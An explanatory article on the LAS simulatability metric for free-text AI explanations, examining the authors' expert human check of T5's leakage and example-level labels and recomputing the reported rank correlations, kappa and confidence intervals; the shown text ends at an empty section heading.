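# Checking automatic explanation metrics against expert human annotators

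## What does an automatic explanation metric measure, and why must it be checked against people?

An automatic explanation metric is a score that a program computes for the explanations an AI model gives of its own outputs. Some of these metrics test whether an explanation makes the model's answers easier to predict. The model being explained, called the task model, does a task such as answering a multiple-choice question and writes a free-text explanation, about a sentence of ordinary prose, to support its answer. A simulator then guesses the task model's answer, once with the explanation and once without it. If the guesses are better with the explanation, it carried some information about the model. In earlier studies the simulators were people, but a second model can also do the guessing, so that no person has to read the explanations.

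*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a metric of this kind, LAS, and applies it to two English datasets. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions, each with three answer choices in the version used. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Other researchers had already collected human-written explanations for both datasets, so Hase and colleagues could train task models to explain their answers and could also run the metric on the human explanations, where the output to guess is the human's label. Their "rationalizing" task models generate the explanation with the answer already fixed, while their "reasoning" models generate it from the input alone.

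### Plausibility, faithfulness and word overlap

Before LAS, researchers mostly scored free-text explanations with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short word sequences a generated text shares with a human reference. What BLEU misses depends on what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that many researchers conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot verify faithfulness by inspecting an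 explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

BLEU uses no information about the model's process, and it can score the wrong explanation higher. Suppose the correct answer is A and the human reference argues for A, but the task model answers B. As Hase and colleagues point out, an explanation that argues for A will then get a higher BLEU score than one that supports the model's answer.

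BLEU is little better at measuring plausibility. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, did not report it, partly because it correlates poorly with human scores and partly because the reference is only one of many explanations that can be valid for an item. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the same criticism of evaluations of today's language models. Two people who label the same post for hate speech may give different reasons, or even different labels, and both may be reasonable, but a metric that measures distance from one person's wording scores the other's explanation as if it were wrong.

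Word overlap also doesn't show whether an explanation helps anybody. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues compared two versions of a task model that learns to answer and explain at the same time. The reasoning version and the rationalizing version had nearly the same BLEU score (19.54 and 19.41), but their LAS scores were −15.83 and 4.34. On average, then, the reasoning version's explanations made the simulator worse at guessing the model's answers. The gap narrowed when the models were retrained with two other random seeds (−5.55 against 2.12, then −4.66 against 2.21), so the original result probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the reasoning version's score was negative and the rationalizing version's positive in all three runs.

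### Simulatability and label leakage

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer, called the simulator, can predict its outputs. An explanation's score is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The subtraction is needed because many outputs are easy to guess from the input alone, and those should not count toward the explanation's score.

How much LAS reveals about faithfulness is debatable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which uses current language models as simulators, starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on *related* inputs. LAS is an easier test, because the simulator predicts the output on the same input that the explanation is about. A model could pass it with a reason invented after the fact, as long as that reason points to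 that output.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. These users are doing a task of their own, not guessing the model's output, but an unfaithful explanation can also get a high simulatability score. A score near zero is more informative, because an explanation that doesn't help predict the output can hardly convey much about the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their review because, they say, it has roots in both faithfulness and plausibility, and that description seems fair for LAS.

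A second difficulty, specific to free text, is that an explanation can give the answer away. "The answer is exhaustion because it is exhaustion" would let any simulator predict the output perfectly, but it explains nothing. This is called label leakage, where the output can be predicted from the explanation alone. The problem is large in practice. With the rationalizing model from the SNLI comparison above, the simulator in Hase and colleagues recovered 99.97% of the outputs from input and explanation together, all but about three of the 9,824 test items. With human explanations it recovered 98.36%, yet the LAS scores were practically equal, at 4.34 and 4.31.

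Hase and colleagues control for leakage by comparing explanations with others of the same leakage status and then combining the results. Discarding every leaking explanation would leave very few, because by the simulator's estimate human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 97% on SNLI. Leaking is also not a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer will often make the answer obvious.

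### How LAS is built

The simulator makes three predictions for every item. Write x for the input, e for the explanation, and s for whether the simulator correctly guesses the task model's output (1 if yes, 0 if no):

- s(x,e) is its success when it receives the input and the explanation;
- s(x) is its success with the input alone;
- s(e) is its success with the explanation alone.

The last of these doubles as the leakage indicator, k = s(e). An item with k = 1 counts as leaking and an item with k = 0 as non-leaking. The gain on a single item, or example-level LAS, is s(x,e) − s(x). It equals 1 if the explanation turned a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it turned a right guess into a wrong one, and 0 if it changed nothing. With n₀ non-leaking and n₁ leaking items, the metric is:

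LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × the sum of s(x,e) − s(x) over all items with k = 0

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × the sum of s(x,e) − s(x) over all items with k = 1

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

In one published item, the question is what marathon runners who have pushed themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are passing out, death and exhaustion. The question alone does not determine the answer, because ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, lists all three among the effects of *running twenty six miles*. The task model answered "exhaustion", with the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted."

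Hase and colleagues report that this explanation leaks and that its example-level LAS is 1. Leaking means s(e) = 1, so the simulator picked "exhaustion" from the explanation alone. An LAS of 1 requires s(x,e) = 1 and s(x) = 0, so the simulator also picked "exhaustion" when given both the question and the explanation, but picked "passing out" or "death" when given only the question. The item belongs to the leaking group and adds 1/n₁ to LAS₁.

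The paper prints four CommonsenseQA items in all, and together they show what the averaging does.

| Question (shortened) | Explanation | Leakage k | Gain s(x,e) − s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are overworked marathoners prone to? | if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted | 1 | 1 |
| Where did John find his old hose, near his car? | garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses | 1 | 1 |
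| Where is there likely to be more than a kosher restaurant? | kosher restaurant is not in new york city | 1 | 0 |
| When do people buy more products? | being able to use | 0 | −1 |

The last explanation, written by a person, repeats one of the wrong answer choices, and this pulled the simulator away from "economic boom". The plain average of the four gains is 0.25. LAS₁ is 2/3 and LAS₀ is −1, so LAS is about −0.17, or −17 on the paper's percentage-point scale. LAS is negative while the plain average is positive because LAS gives the single non-leaking item as much weight as the three leaking ones combined. This is only an illustration, because two of the explanations come from people and two from a model, and a real LAS score covers one source at a time.

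The two groups are weighted equally so that the larger one doesn't dominate the score. But if 97% of human explanations on SNLI leak, roughly 300 non-leaking test items determine half of the score, and each counts as much as about 32 leaking ones. An error in the leakage indicator can therefore change the score substantially.

The two halves of the formula also measure somewhat different things. In the leaking group, the simulator can already guess the output from the explanation alone. If it still guesses correctly once the input is added, the gain is 1 − s(x), and LAS₁ is the share of leaking items that the simulator guessed wrong from the input alone. Only in the non-leaking group must the simulator combine the explanation with the input to gain from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues give an example of an explanation that complements the question instead of replacing it. For the question of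 what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". In their experiments on the same version of CommonsenseQA, a model given only human explanations chose the correct answer 84.84% of the time, and a model also given the question reached 90.42%.

### How the simulator learned to predict

The simulator in Hase and colleagues was T5-Base, a pretrained language model that is very small by present standards, with 220 million parameters. They trained a separate simulator for each source of explanations. Each training example joined an input and its explanation into one text. The target was the task model's output, even when that output was wrong, so the simulator learned to imitate a particular task model rather than to solve the task.

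One simulator has to make all three predictions, so the team trained it on incomplete examples, randomly deleting the whole explanation from some and the whole input from others. Without these deletions, the simulators relied too heavily on explanations and did worse than models trained on inputs alone when given only the input. That would have lowered s(x) and made every explanation look more helpful than it was.

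On SNLI, 40% of the training weight went to the input and explanation together, 40% to the input alone and 20% to the explanation alone. On CommonsenseQA the split was 50%, 50% and zero, so the simulator was never trained to predict from the explanation alone, which is the prediction that decides whether an explanation leaks. In the code released with Hase (2020), "explanation alone" on CommonsenseQA means that the program removes the question but keeps the three answer choices. In the marathon example, the simulator was therefore given "passing out, death, and exhaustion" when it matched "exhausted" to the third choice. With three choices, a simulator that learned nothing from an explanation would still pick the right answer about a third of the time, and the metric would record a leak.

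Hase and colleagues tested how much LAS depends on this yes-or-no indicator. They replaced it with a calibrated probability of leakage, sorted the items into bins, and varied the number of bins from 2 to 100. LAS typically changed by less than a point, so the number of bins seems to matter little. But the probabilities come from the same simulator, so the test doesn't show whether a person would judge that the same explanations leak.

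Changing the simulator itself had a larger effect. Replacing T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, lowered the LAS score of the human explanations on SNLI from 4.31 (± 1.97) to −1.09 (± 2.69), even though the explanations and human labels stayed the same. The explanations appear to help a little when T5 is the simulator, but to have no effect or do slight harm when RoBERTa is. LAS alone can't be used to determine which simulator is closer to a human reader.

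The simulator may not be a close match for a human reader, for two reasons. First, it is trained on thousands of the task model's answers (7,610 training questions for CommonsenseQA), so it may pick up regularities in the model's wording that a person would miss. Second, a person knows much more about things like marathons and hoses than a small language model does, and may need no explanation where the simulator needs one. The first difference would make the metric overstate how much explanations help people. The second could make it too high or too low, depending on whether the explanation helped the simulator or confused it.

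LAS is meant to measure how an explanation helps a human observer, but a model produced every number that goes into it, including the leakage labels that determine how those numbers are weighted. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that they would ideally have used only expert human simulators, and three of them did the simulator's task by hand for a sample of the items.

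## How did experts check the leakage and simulatability labels by hand?

The three annotators were Peter Hase, Shiyue Zhang and Harry Xie, the first three authors of the LAS paper. They took the simulator's place for 600 data points and made the same predictions that T5 had made, which gave each point one set of labels from a model and one from people. Hase and colleagues call this an expert simulation. (In a separate check, crowd workers rated the quality of explanations.)

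The 600 points form four groups of 150, one for each combination of dataset (CommonsenseQA or SNLI) and source of explanations. One source was the people who had written explanations for the datasets. The other was ST-RA ("serial-task, rationalizing"), a task model that the team built from two T5 models. The first T5 model writes an explanation for every possible answer, each time as if that answer were correct. The second reads the input with each explanation separately and scores the corresponding answer. ST-RA outputs the highest-scoring answer and its explanation. On the marathon question, ST-RA would have written an explanation each for "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion" before choosing "exhaustion".

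ST-RA had the highest LAS scores of any model in the paper, 6.74 on SNLI and 10.32 on CommonsenseQA. The human explanations scored 4.31 and 14.73.

### Three people for every item

T5 made three predictions per item, so the experts had three roles. One annotator saw the input and the explanation, one saw only the input, and one saw only the explanation. Roles were assigned at random for each item. Each annotator saw every item exactly once and gave 600 responses, for a total of 1,800.

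The experts' labels use the same definitions as T5's, except that the three guesses come from three different people. Leakage depends on the guess of the annotator who saw only the explanation, and example-level LAS depends on the guesses of the other two.

For the marathon item, the experts' labels matched T5's, with the explanation marked as leaking and given an example-level LAS of 1. These labels mean that one author picked "exhaustion" after reading only the explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A second author read both the question and the explanation and also picked "exhaustion". The third read only the question and picked "passing out" or "death".

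The check uses three people because a person who has read an explanation can't forget it before answering the question without it. T5 doesn't have this problem because its earlier predictions don't affect later ones.

The experts also had no training period in which to learn what ST-RA's mistakes tend to look like, whereas T5 had learned from thousands of ST-RA's answers, including the wrong ones. This matters because ST-RA answers only about 69% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Even a person who knew every correct answer would fail to predict its output on roughly three questions in ten, unless the explanation revealed the mistake.

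### A sample balanced on the proxy's own labels

Hase and colleagues chose points so that the sample was roughly balanced across T5's labels. A random sample would have contained very few non-leaking explanations. By T5's estimate, about 3% of the human explanations on SNLI don't leak, which would be four or five out of 150. The released analysis code checks the balance separately for each source of explanations. It does this by whether T5 guessed correctly from the explanation alone and whether it guessed correctly from the input and explanation together.

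The balance is only rough, since 214 of the 600 explanations are non-leaking by T5's label and 386 are leaking, but 214 is enough for a useful comparison. The sample heavily overrepresents unusual items, including those on which T5 failed, so the counts below can't be used to estimate how often leakage or disagreement occurs in the full datasets.

### The counts

This is how the leakage labels compare:

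| | Experts: non-leaking | Experts: leaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5: non-leaking | 127 | 87 | 214 |
| T5: leaking | 45 | 341 | 386 |
| Total | 172 | 428 | 600 |

And this is the same comparison for example-level LAS:

| | Experts: −1 | Experts: 0 | Experts: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5: −1 | 23 | 56 | 6 | 85 |
| T5: 0 | 29 | 278 | 49 | 356 |
| T5: 1 | 5 | 104 | 50 | 159 |
| Total | 57 | 438 | 105 | 600 |

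The labels match on 468 points for leakage and on 351 for example-level LAS. Hase and colleagues summarise each table with Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values. They report 0.53 for leakage, which they call strong, and 0.29 for example-level LAS, which they call moderate. Hase's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models* (2024), gives the same counts and correlations.

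The code calculates the first figure, the leakage correlation, from only the 300 SNLI points, although the tables pool both datasets and the correlation for example-level LAS uses all 600 points. The pooled counts give a slightly different leakage correlation of 0.51. Using only SNLI makes T5 look slightly better, because the simulator was trained to predict from the explanation alone on SNLI but not on CommonsenseQA.

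Hase and colleagues write that they pooled the data because the trends were similar across datasets and explanation sources. The code produces a separate table for each group, but the paper prints only the combined ones, and the repository doesn't include the experts' responses. Outsiders can therefore recompute the pooled results but can't check how similar the groups were.

### A gain measured across two people

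Using different people for different roles has a cost. Call the annotator who saw input and explanation A, and the one who saw only the input B. The human example-level LAS is s_A(x,e) − s_B(x), which can also be written as:

[s_A(x,e) − s_A(x)] + [s_A(x) − s_B(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of the explanation on one reader, which the metric is supposed to capture. The second is the difference between two readers who both have only the input, so it doesn't depend on the explanation. Nobody can separate the two because A never answered without the explanation, so s_A(x) is unknown. On the marathon item, the author who picked "exhaustion" with the explanation might have picked it anyway.

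Because the roles were assigned at random, the second bracket averages out to zero over many items, so comparing averages is fair. In this sample, the experts guessed correctly 8 percentage points more often with the explanation than without it (105 gains minus 57 losses, out of 600). On a single item, though, the second bracket can be −1, 0 or 1, and a correlation between item labels depends on these individual values.

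It is hard to say how much noise this adds. If two annotators were each right 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of items (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even if the explanations were useless. Only 162 of the 600 values (27%) were non-zero, so the annotators' mistakes probably tended to fall on the same hard items. Some of those 162 values must still come from differences between the annotators. Such noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero, so 0.29 may understate how well T5's labels would match a cleaner human measurement.

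The leakage label involves only one person, but a lucky guess still counts as a leak, as it does for T5. If the experts were guessing blindly among three answers on all 172 explanations they got wrong, about 86 of the 428 "leaking" labels would be lucky guesses. The true number is probably smaller, since some explanations will have misled the annotators rather than left them to guess.

### No measure of agreement between the experts

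Researchers usually estimate how noisy human labels are by having two people label the same items and measuring how often they agree. Here, agreement can't be calculated because no two experts had the same role on the same point. With three annotators and three roles, getting a second label would have required a fourth person or leaving a role empty on some points.

This makes the correlations harder to judge, because the study doesn't establish how closely two experts doing the same job would agree. If their example-level LAS scores correlated at only 0.35, T5's 0.29 would be nearly as good as a human replacement could achieve, but if they correlated at 0.8, T5 would be a poor substitute.

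*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a recent audit of annotation practices, includes a comparison that is missing here, between how well people agree with each other and how well a model agrees with them. Agreement between people is needed to interpret the model's score. The audit used a language model to extract details of human annotation from research papers, and at least two people independently did the same for a small set of papers. The people agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best model agreed with the final human labels at 0.606.

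Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers and found that researchers often don't report how they trained annotators or how well the annotators agreed, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model. Hase and colleagues say that their annotators received no training, and they describe the assignment of roles clearly enough to show why there is no agreement figure.

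### Authors as annotators

Hase, Zhang and Xie were testing their own metric, so they had an interest in a good result, but the task gave them little room to bias it. Each response either matched the task model's output or didn't, whereas a rating scale would have let a sympathetic annotator be generous. To raise the correlation on purpose, an annotator would have needed to know which items T5 had guessed correctly.

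Familiarity seems the more serious concern. The three researchers who annotated the explanations had also built ST-RA and had presumably read many of its explanations, so they may have recognised its typical phrasing even without a formal training period. They probably also knew where each explanation came from, because the analysis code keeps the human and ST-RA explanations in separate tables for each annotator. This is partly legitimate, since a simulator has to know whether it is guessing a person's label or a model's answer. But the study therefore compares T5 with people who knew the models well. An ordinary user of an AI system might find the same explanations less informative.

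### How often the experts themselves were right

The experts' own task accuracy was 70% (± 7.33) on SNLI and 72% (± 7.19) on CommonsenseQA. These margins fit 150 responses per dataset, the number of input-only responses on the points with human explanations. Accuracy here is therefore most likely how often an expert chose the dataset's answer when given only the question or the sentence pair.

That looks low for experts, given that ST-RA agrees with the SNLI labels almost 88% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the sample contains an unusually large share of items that were difficult for T5. ST-RA was also trained on the dataset's labels, while the experts relied on their own reading.

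The labels themselves are also part of the reason. Hase and colleagues note that Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski obtained similar accuracies in 2019 when they had people relabel SNLI items. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) recounts that that study used 50 independent annotators and found the disagreements reproducible, so carelessness can't explain them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) cites a similar result for RTE1, an older dataset of the same kind, where human judges reached only 91% agreement even after researchers had removed the problematic examples.

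One of the SNLI items in the expert study shows how this affects the labels. The first sentence is "A man of the cloth puts a black substance on a man's forehead", and the second is "The men are at church". A reader who thinks of Ash Wednesday may well decide that the second sentence follows. The dataset's label is "neutral", meaning that it neither follows nor contradicts, and the human explanation is "You can not infer they are at church." The experts' example-level LAS for this item is 1, so the author who saw only the two sentences chose something other than "neutral". That choice is defensible. The explanation helps a reader predict the label by showing how strictly its writer interpreted "follows".

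The input-only annotator's accuracy also limits the possible human scores. Where that annotator was right, the explanation cannot improve the answer, so the score must be 0 or −1. A score of 1 is possible only where the annotator was wrong, on 28% to 30% of the points with human explanations.

### Single labels and whole methods

The expert simulation tests whether T5's labels for individual explanations match the labels people would give. A sample of 600 points is reasonable for that purpose, although Hase and colleagues say it is less than 1% of the data. But researchers mainly use LAS to compare methods of generating explanations, and the study can't show whether people would rank those methods as LAS does.

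The paper's main comparison covers explanations from four models and from human writers, but the experts did simulations for only two of these five sources. Even for those two, the sample is too small to confirm which scores higher. Based on the spread of the experts' scores, an average gain over 150 data points has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, while the LAS scores of ST-RA and the human explanations differ by only 2.4 points on SNLI and 4.4 on CommonsenseQA.

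The most important omission is the reasoning models, which write their explanations before the answer is fixed. One of the paper's main findings is that they do worse than rationalizing models, but this is based entirely on automatic simulators (T5 and, in a smaller check on SNLI, RoBERTa). The multi-task reasoning model had a LAS score of −15.83 on SNLI because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. In the expert study, however, 56 of the 85 explanations that misled T5 made no difference to the experts' success. If the same is true of the reasoning model's explanations, they would mislead people less than its LAS score suggests, but no expert simulated that model.

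## What do rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.29 tell us?

Hase and colleagues argue that T5 can substitute for human simulators, citing its correlations with the experts, 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for example-level LAS. A reader can recompute both figures from the printed counts, apart from a small complication with the 0.53, but it is harder to say whether they are high enough to justify the substitution.

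### Ranks, ties and the phi coefficient

Spearman's ρ measures how far two variables put the same items in the same order. To compute it, sort the items by each variable, replace every value with its rank, and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two lists of ranks. If item i has ranks Rᵢ and Sᵢ, and both lists have the average rank M, then:

ρ = Σ(Rᵢ − M)(Sᵢ − M) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − M)² × Σ(Sᵢ − M)²]

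A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Nearly all the items are tied because the labels have only two or three possible values. Each tied item normally gets the average of the ranks its group occupies. T5 marked 214 explanations as non-leaking. These occupy ranks 1 to 214, so each gets 107.5, and each of the 386 leaking ones gets 407.5. The experts' labels become ranks of 86.5 and 386.5 in the same way.

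In both lists the two ranks are 300 apart, which is half the sample size, and this is true of any variable with two categories. Ranking has only replaced 0 and 1 with two other numbers, and shifting or stretching a scale doesn't affect a correlation. For two yes/no variables, Spearman's ρ therefore equals the Pearson correlation of the original zeros and ones. Statisticians call this number the phi coefficient (φ), and it has a simple formula for a two-by-two table. Multiply the two cells where the labels match, subtract the product of the two cells where they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

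φ = (127 × 341 − 87 × 45) / √(214 × 386 × 172 × 428) = 39,392 / 77,981 ≈ 0.505

Hase and colleagues report 0.53 for this table, slightly more than its counts give. The calculations below use 0.505.

Example-level LAS has three values, and the ranks are these:

| | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with this label from T5 | 85 | 356 | 159 |
| Average rank | 43 | 263.5 | 521 |
| Items with this label from the experts | 57 | 438 | 105 |
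| Average rank | 29 | 276.5 | 548 |

Putting these ranks and the nine cells of the table into the formula for ρ gives 0.288, which rounds to the published 0.29. The Pearson correlation of the raw values −1, 0 and 1 is 0.291. Hase and colleagues also note that Pearson's coefficient and Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, gave nearly the same results as Spearman's.

Many textbooks give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is exact only when there are no ties. For example-level LAS it would give 0.51, nearly twice the correct value.

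### What counts as strong

Hase and colleagues take the words "strong" and "moderate" from Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on statistical power. Cohen suggested calling a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. He meant these as rough conventions for behavioural scientists who had no better guide when planning a study. On his scale, 0.53 is large and 0.29 is just below medium.

The label for a correlation depends on the scale used. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested language models as judges of whether an answer is accurate. On their scale, 0.30 to 0.59 is moderate and 0.10 to 0.29 is weak, so both LAS correlations would drop by a grade. They also exclude any judge whose correlation with people is below 0.80.

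The stricter standard seems more appropriate here because T5 and the experts are supposed to be measuring the same thing. Behavioural scientists often correlate two different things, such as a personality trait and a habit, where 0.5 would be a remarkable finding. If two thermometers in the same room correlated at 0.5, we would doubt both. But human labels are much noisier than thermometer readings, and no fixed scale takes that into account.

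The p-values don't help answer this question. Hase and colleagues report p < 10⁻¹⁵ for leakage and p < 10⁻¹² for example-level LAS. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two sets of labels were unrelated. These values rule out the possibility that T5's labels are unrelated to the experts', but they are so small largely because the sample is large. With 600 items, a correlation of only 0.08 would pass the usual 5% threshold, whereas with 20 items, a correlation of 0.29 would have a p-value of about 0.2.

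A confidence interval is more useful because it gives a range of plausible values for the correlation. The standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the two ends of a 95% interval for z, which are then converted back to correlations. For n = 600, the standard error is 0.041, and the 95% intervals are about 0.21 to 0.36 for example-level LAS and 0.44 to 0.56 for leakage.

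These intervals are approximate because Fisher derived the method for continuous, bell-shaped variables. A formula designed for two-by-two tables gives a slightly wider interval for leakage, 0.43 to 0.58. So the leakage correlation could be above or below Cohen's threshold for "large", but example-level LAS almost certainly has a weaker correlation than leakage.

### Correlation is not agreement

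A proxy can correlate well with people and still give different labels. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with them is 0.95, because it puts the answers in almost the same order, but its agreement is only moderate. Of the 54 real judges they tested, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also passed their test of agreement.

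The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items with matching labels, which is 78% for leakage and 58.5% for example-level LAS. But some matches would occur even if the labels were unrelated, and more of them if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa (κ), also named after Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matches. Pₑ is the share expected by chance, found by multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each label and adding up the products. For leakage, T5 and the experts both chose "leaking" most of the time, so their labels would match on 56% of items even if they were unrelated. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.561)/(1 − 0.561), or about 0.50. For example-level LAS, the agreement expected by chance is 49%, and kappa is 0.18. On the kappa scale that Han and colleagues use, 0.50 is "moderate" and 0.18 is "slight".

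| | Leakage | Example-level LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which T5 and the experts match | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Matches if every item had the experts' most common label | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| κ with quadratic weights | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.505 | 0.288 |

As the second row of the table shows, a program that ignored the explanations and gave every item an example-level LAS of 0 would match the experts on 73% of items, far more than T5 does. Such a program could never distinguish a helpful explanation from a misleading one, and its kappa would be zero. T5 matches the experts less often, but its scores carry some information about their labels. The experts recorded a gain on 31% of the items where T5 recorded one, compared with 7% of the items where T5 recorded a loss.

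Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches alike, which is too harsh for labels with a natural order, because a 0 in place of a 1 is a smaller error than a −1 in place of a 1. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which compares automatic judges with five experts, makes this point about one of its graded scores and therefore uses quadratic weights, which penalise each mismatch by the square of the distance between the two labels. In the LAS study, 238 of the 249 mismatches were only one step apart, and quadratic weights raise kappa from 0.18 to 0.28, close to the correlation of 0.29. T5's labels often differ from the experts' on whether an explanation made any difference, but the two are rarely opposite.

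Kappa has its own weakness when one label dominates. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained people rate nine language models' outputs. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28. Most ratings were high, so chance agreement was high too, and a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) nevertheless prefers kappa to F1, a common accuracy score, for imbalanced ratings. The researchers expected their judges to give mostly negative ratings and considered kappa more robust to that imbalance.

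Correcting for chance denies credit to a judge that always gives the most common answer, but it also makes the result depend on how common that answer is. It is safest to publish both the raw agreement and the corrected figure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, calls the gap between the two informative. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how language models handle new Korean words, also describes the sample behind each figure and the direction in which judge and human disagree. Hase and colleagues reported neither raw agreement nor kappa, but they printed the full tables, which is better still because readers can compute whichever statistic they prefer.

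The right statistic also depends on what the labels are for. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses rank correlations because its purpose is to rank AI systems, and kappa for pass/fail decisions. It also reports the average size of the error in grade points, which correlations don't measure. By the same reasoning, kappa suits the leakage label, which sorts each explanation into one of two groups. Example-level LAS feeds into an average, so the size and direction of its errors matter more.

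### Why neither coefficient could have reached 1

Phi can reach 1 only if both raters assign each label the same number of times. T5 marked 214 explanations as non-leaking and the experts marked 172, so they had to disagree on at least 42. If those had been the only disagreements, phi would have been 0.85, the maximum possible with these counts. The corresponding maximum for example-level LAS is 0.81.

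Some researchers divide phi by its maximum, which would raise the leakage figure from 0.505 to 0.59. That would overstate the agreement here, because T5 labeled explanations as non-leaking more often than the experts did, and dividing by the maximum would discount this difference even though it is a real disagreement.

The sample's make-up matters at least as much, since correlations tend to be higher when both labels are well represented, as in this balanced sample. The experts judged 59% of the explanations T5 marked as non-leaking to be non-leaking, and 12% of those it marked as leaking. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that these rates also held in the full datasets. If T5 marked 15% of explanations as non-leaking, about the rate for human explanations on CommonsenseQA, phi would be 0.44. At 3%, the rate for human explanations on SNLI, it would be 0.24.

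The rates may well differ between datasets, so these figures are not estimates of the true correlations. But they show that 0.505 describes a balanced sample and that the same simulator could look much weaker on an ordinary one.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Random errors in the labels usually pull the correlation in the opposite direction from a balanced sample, making the proxy look worse than it is. The classical formula is:

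observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The reliability of a set of labels is the correlation between two independent attempts to label the same items. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of what that correlation would be if the labels had no noise.

Nobody can make this correction for the expert study, because no two experts had the same role on the same item, so the reliability of their labels is unknown. The corrected correlation depends heavily on that reliability. Assuming T5's labels are perfectly repeatable, which is fair if the question is about this one trained simulator, the corrected correlation would be 0.32 if the reliability of the experts' example-level LAS were 0.8, and 0.49 if it were 0.35. With a reliability of 0.35, even a perfect proxy, one that always gave the noise-free human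 value, would correlate with the experts' actual labels at only 0.59.

The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to the true value, but they can't be with so few possible labels. Any wrong label is too low for an item whose true value is 1 and too high for an item whose true value is −1. The corrected figure would therefore be only a rough guide, even if the reliability were known.

Studies that do measure human agreement show the effect of noise. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used Spearman's ρ with a correction for ties and found that language models' judgments correlated better with people's on the qualities that people agreed about more. For helpfulness and completeness, where alpha was 0.47 compared with an average of 0.28, the correlations exceeded 0.4. They conclude that the same qualities are hard for people and models to judge.

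Recent studies therefore measure how well a judge agrees with people and how well people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, six annotators and a language model checked responses for violations of a rubric. The model agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* the judge's kappa for the graded score was 0.84, and the kappas for pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

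T5's kappa of 0.50 for leakage is well below these figures. The comparison isn't quite fair, because applying a written rubric is a different task from guessing a model's answer, and people may agree less when guessing.

BenGER relies mainly on the alt-test, a procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace a human reviewer. The test checks whether the judge agrees with the other reviewers about as well as the person it would replace does, so it needs several people to label the same items in the same role.

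### Items and methods

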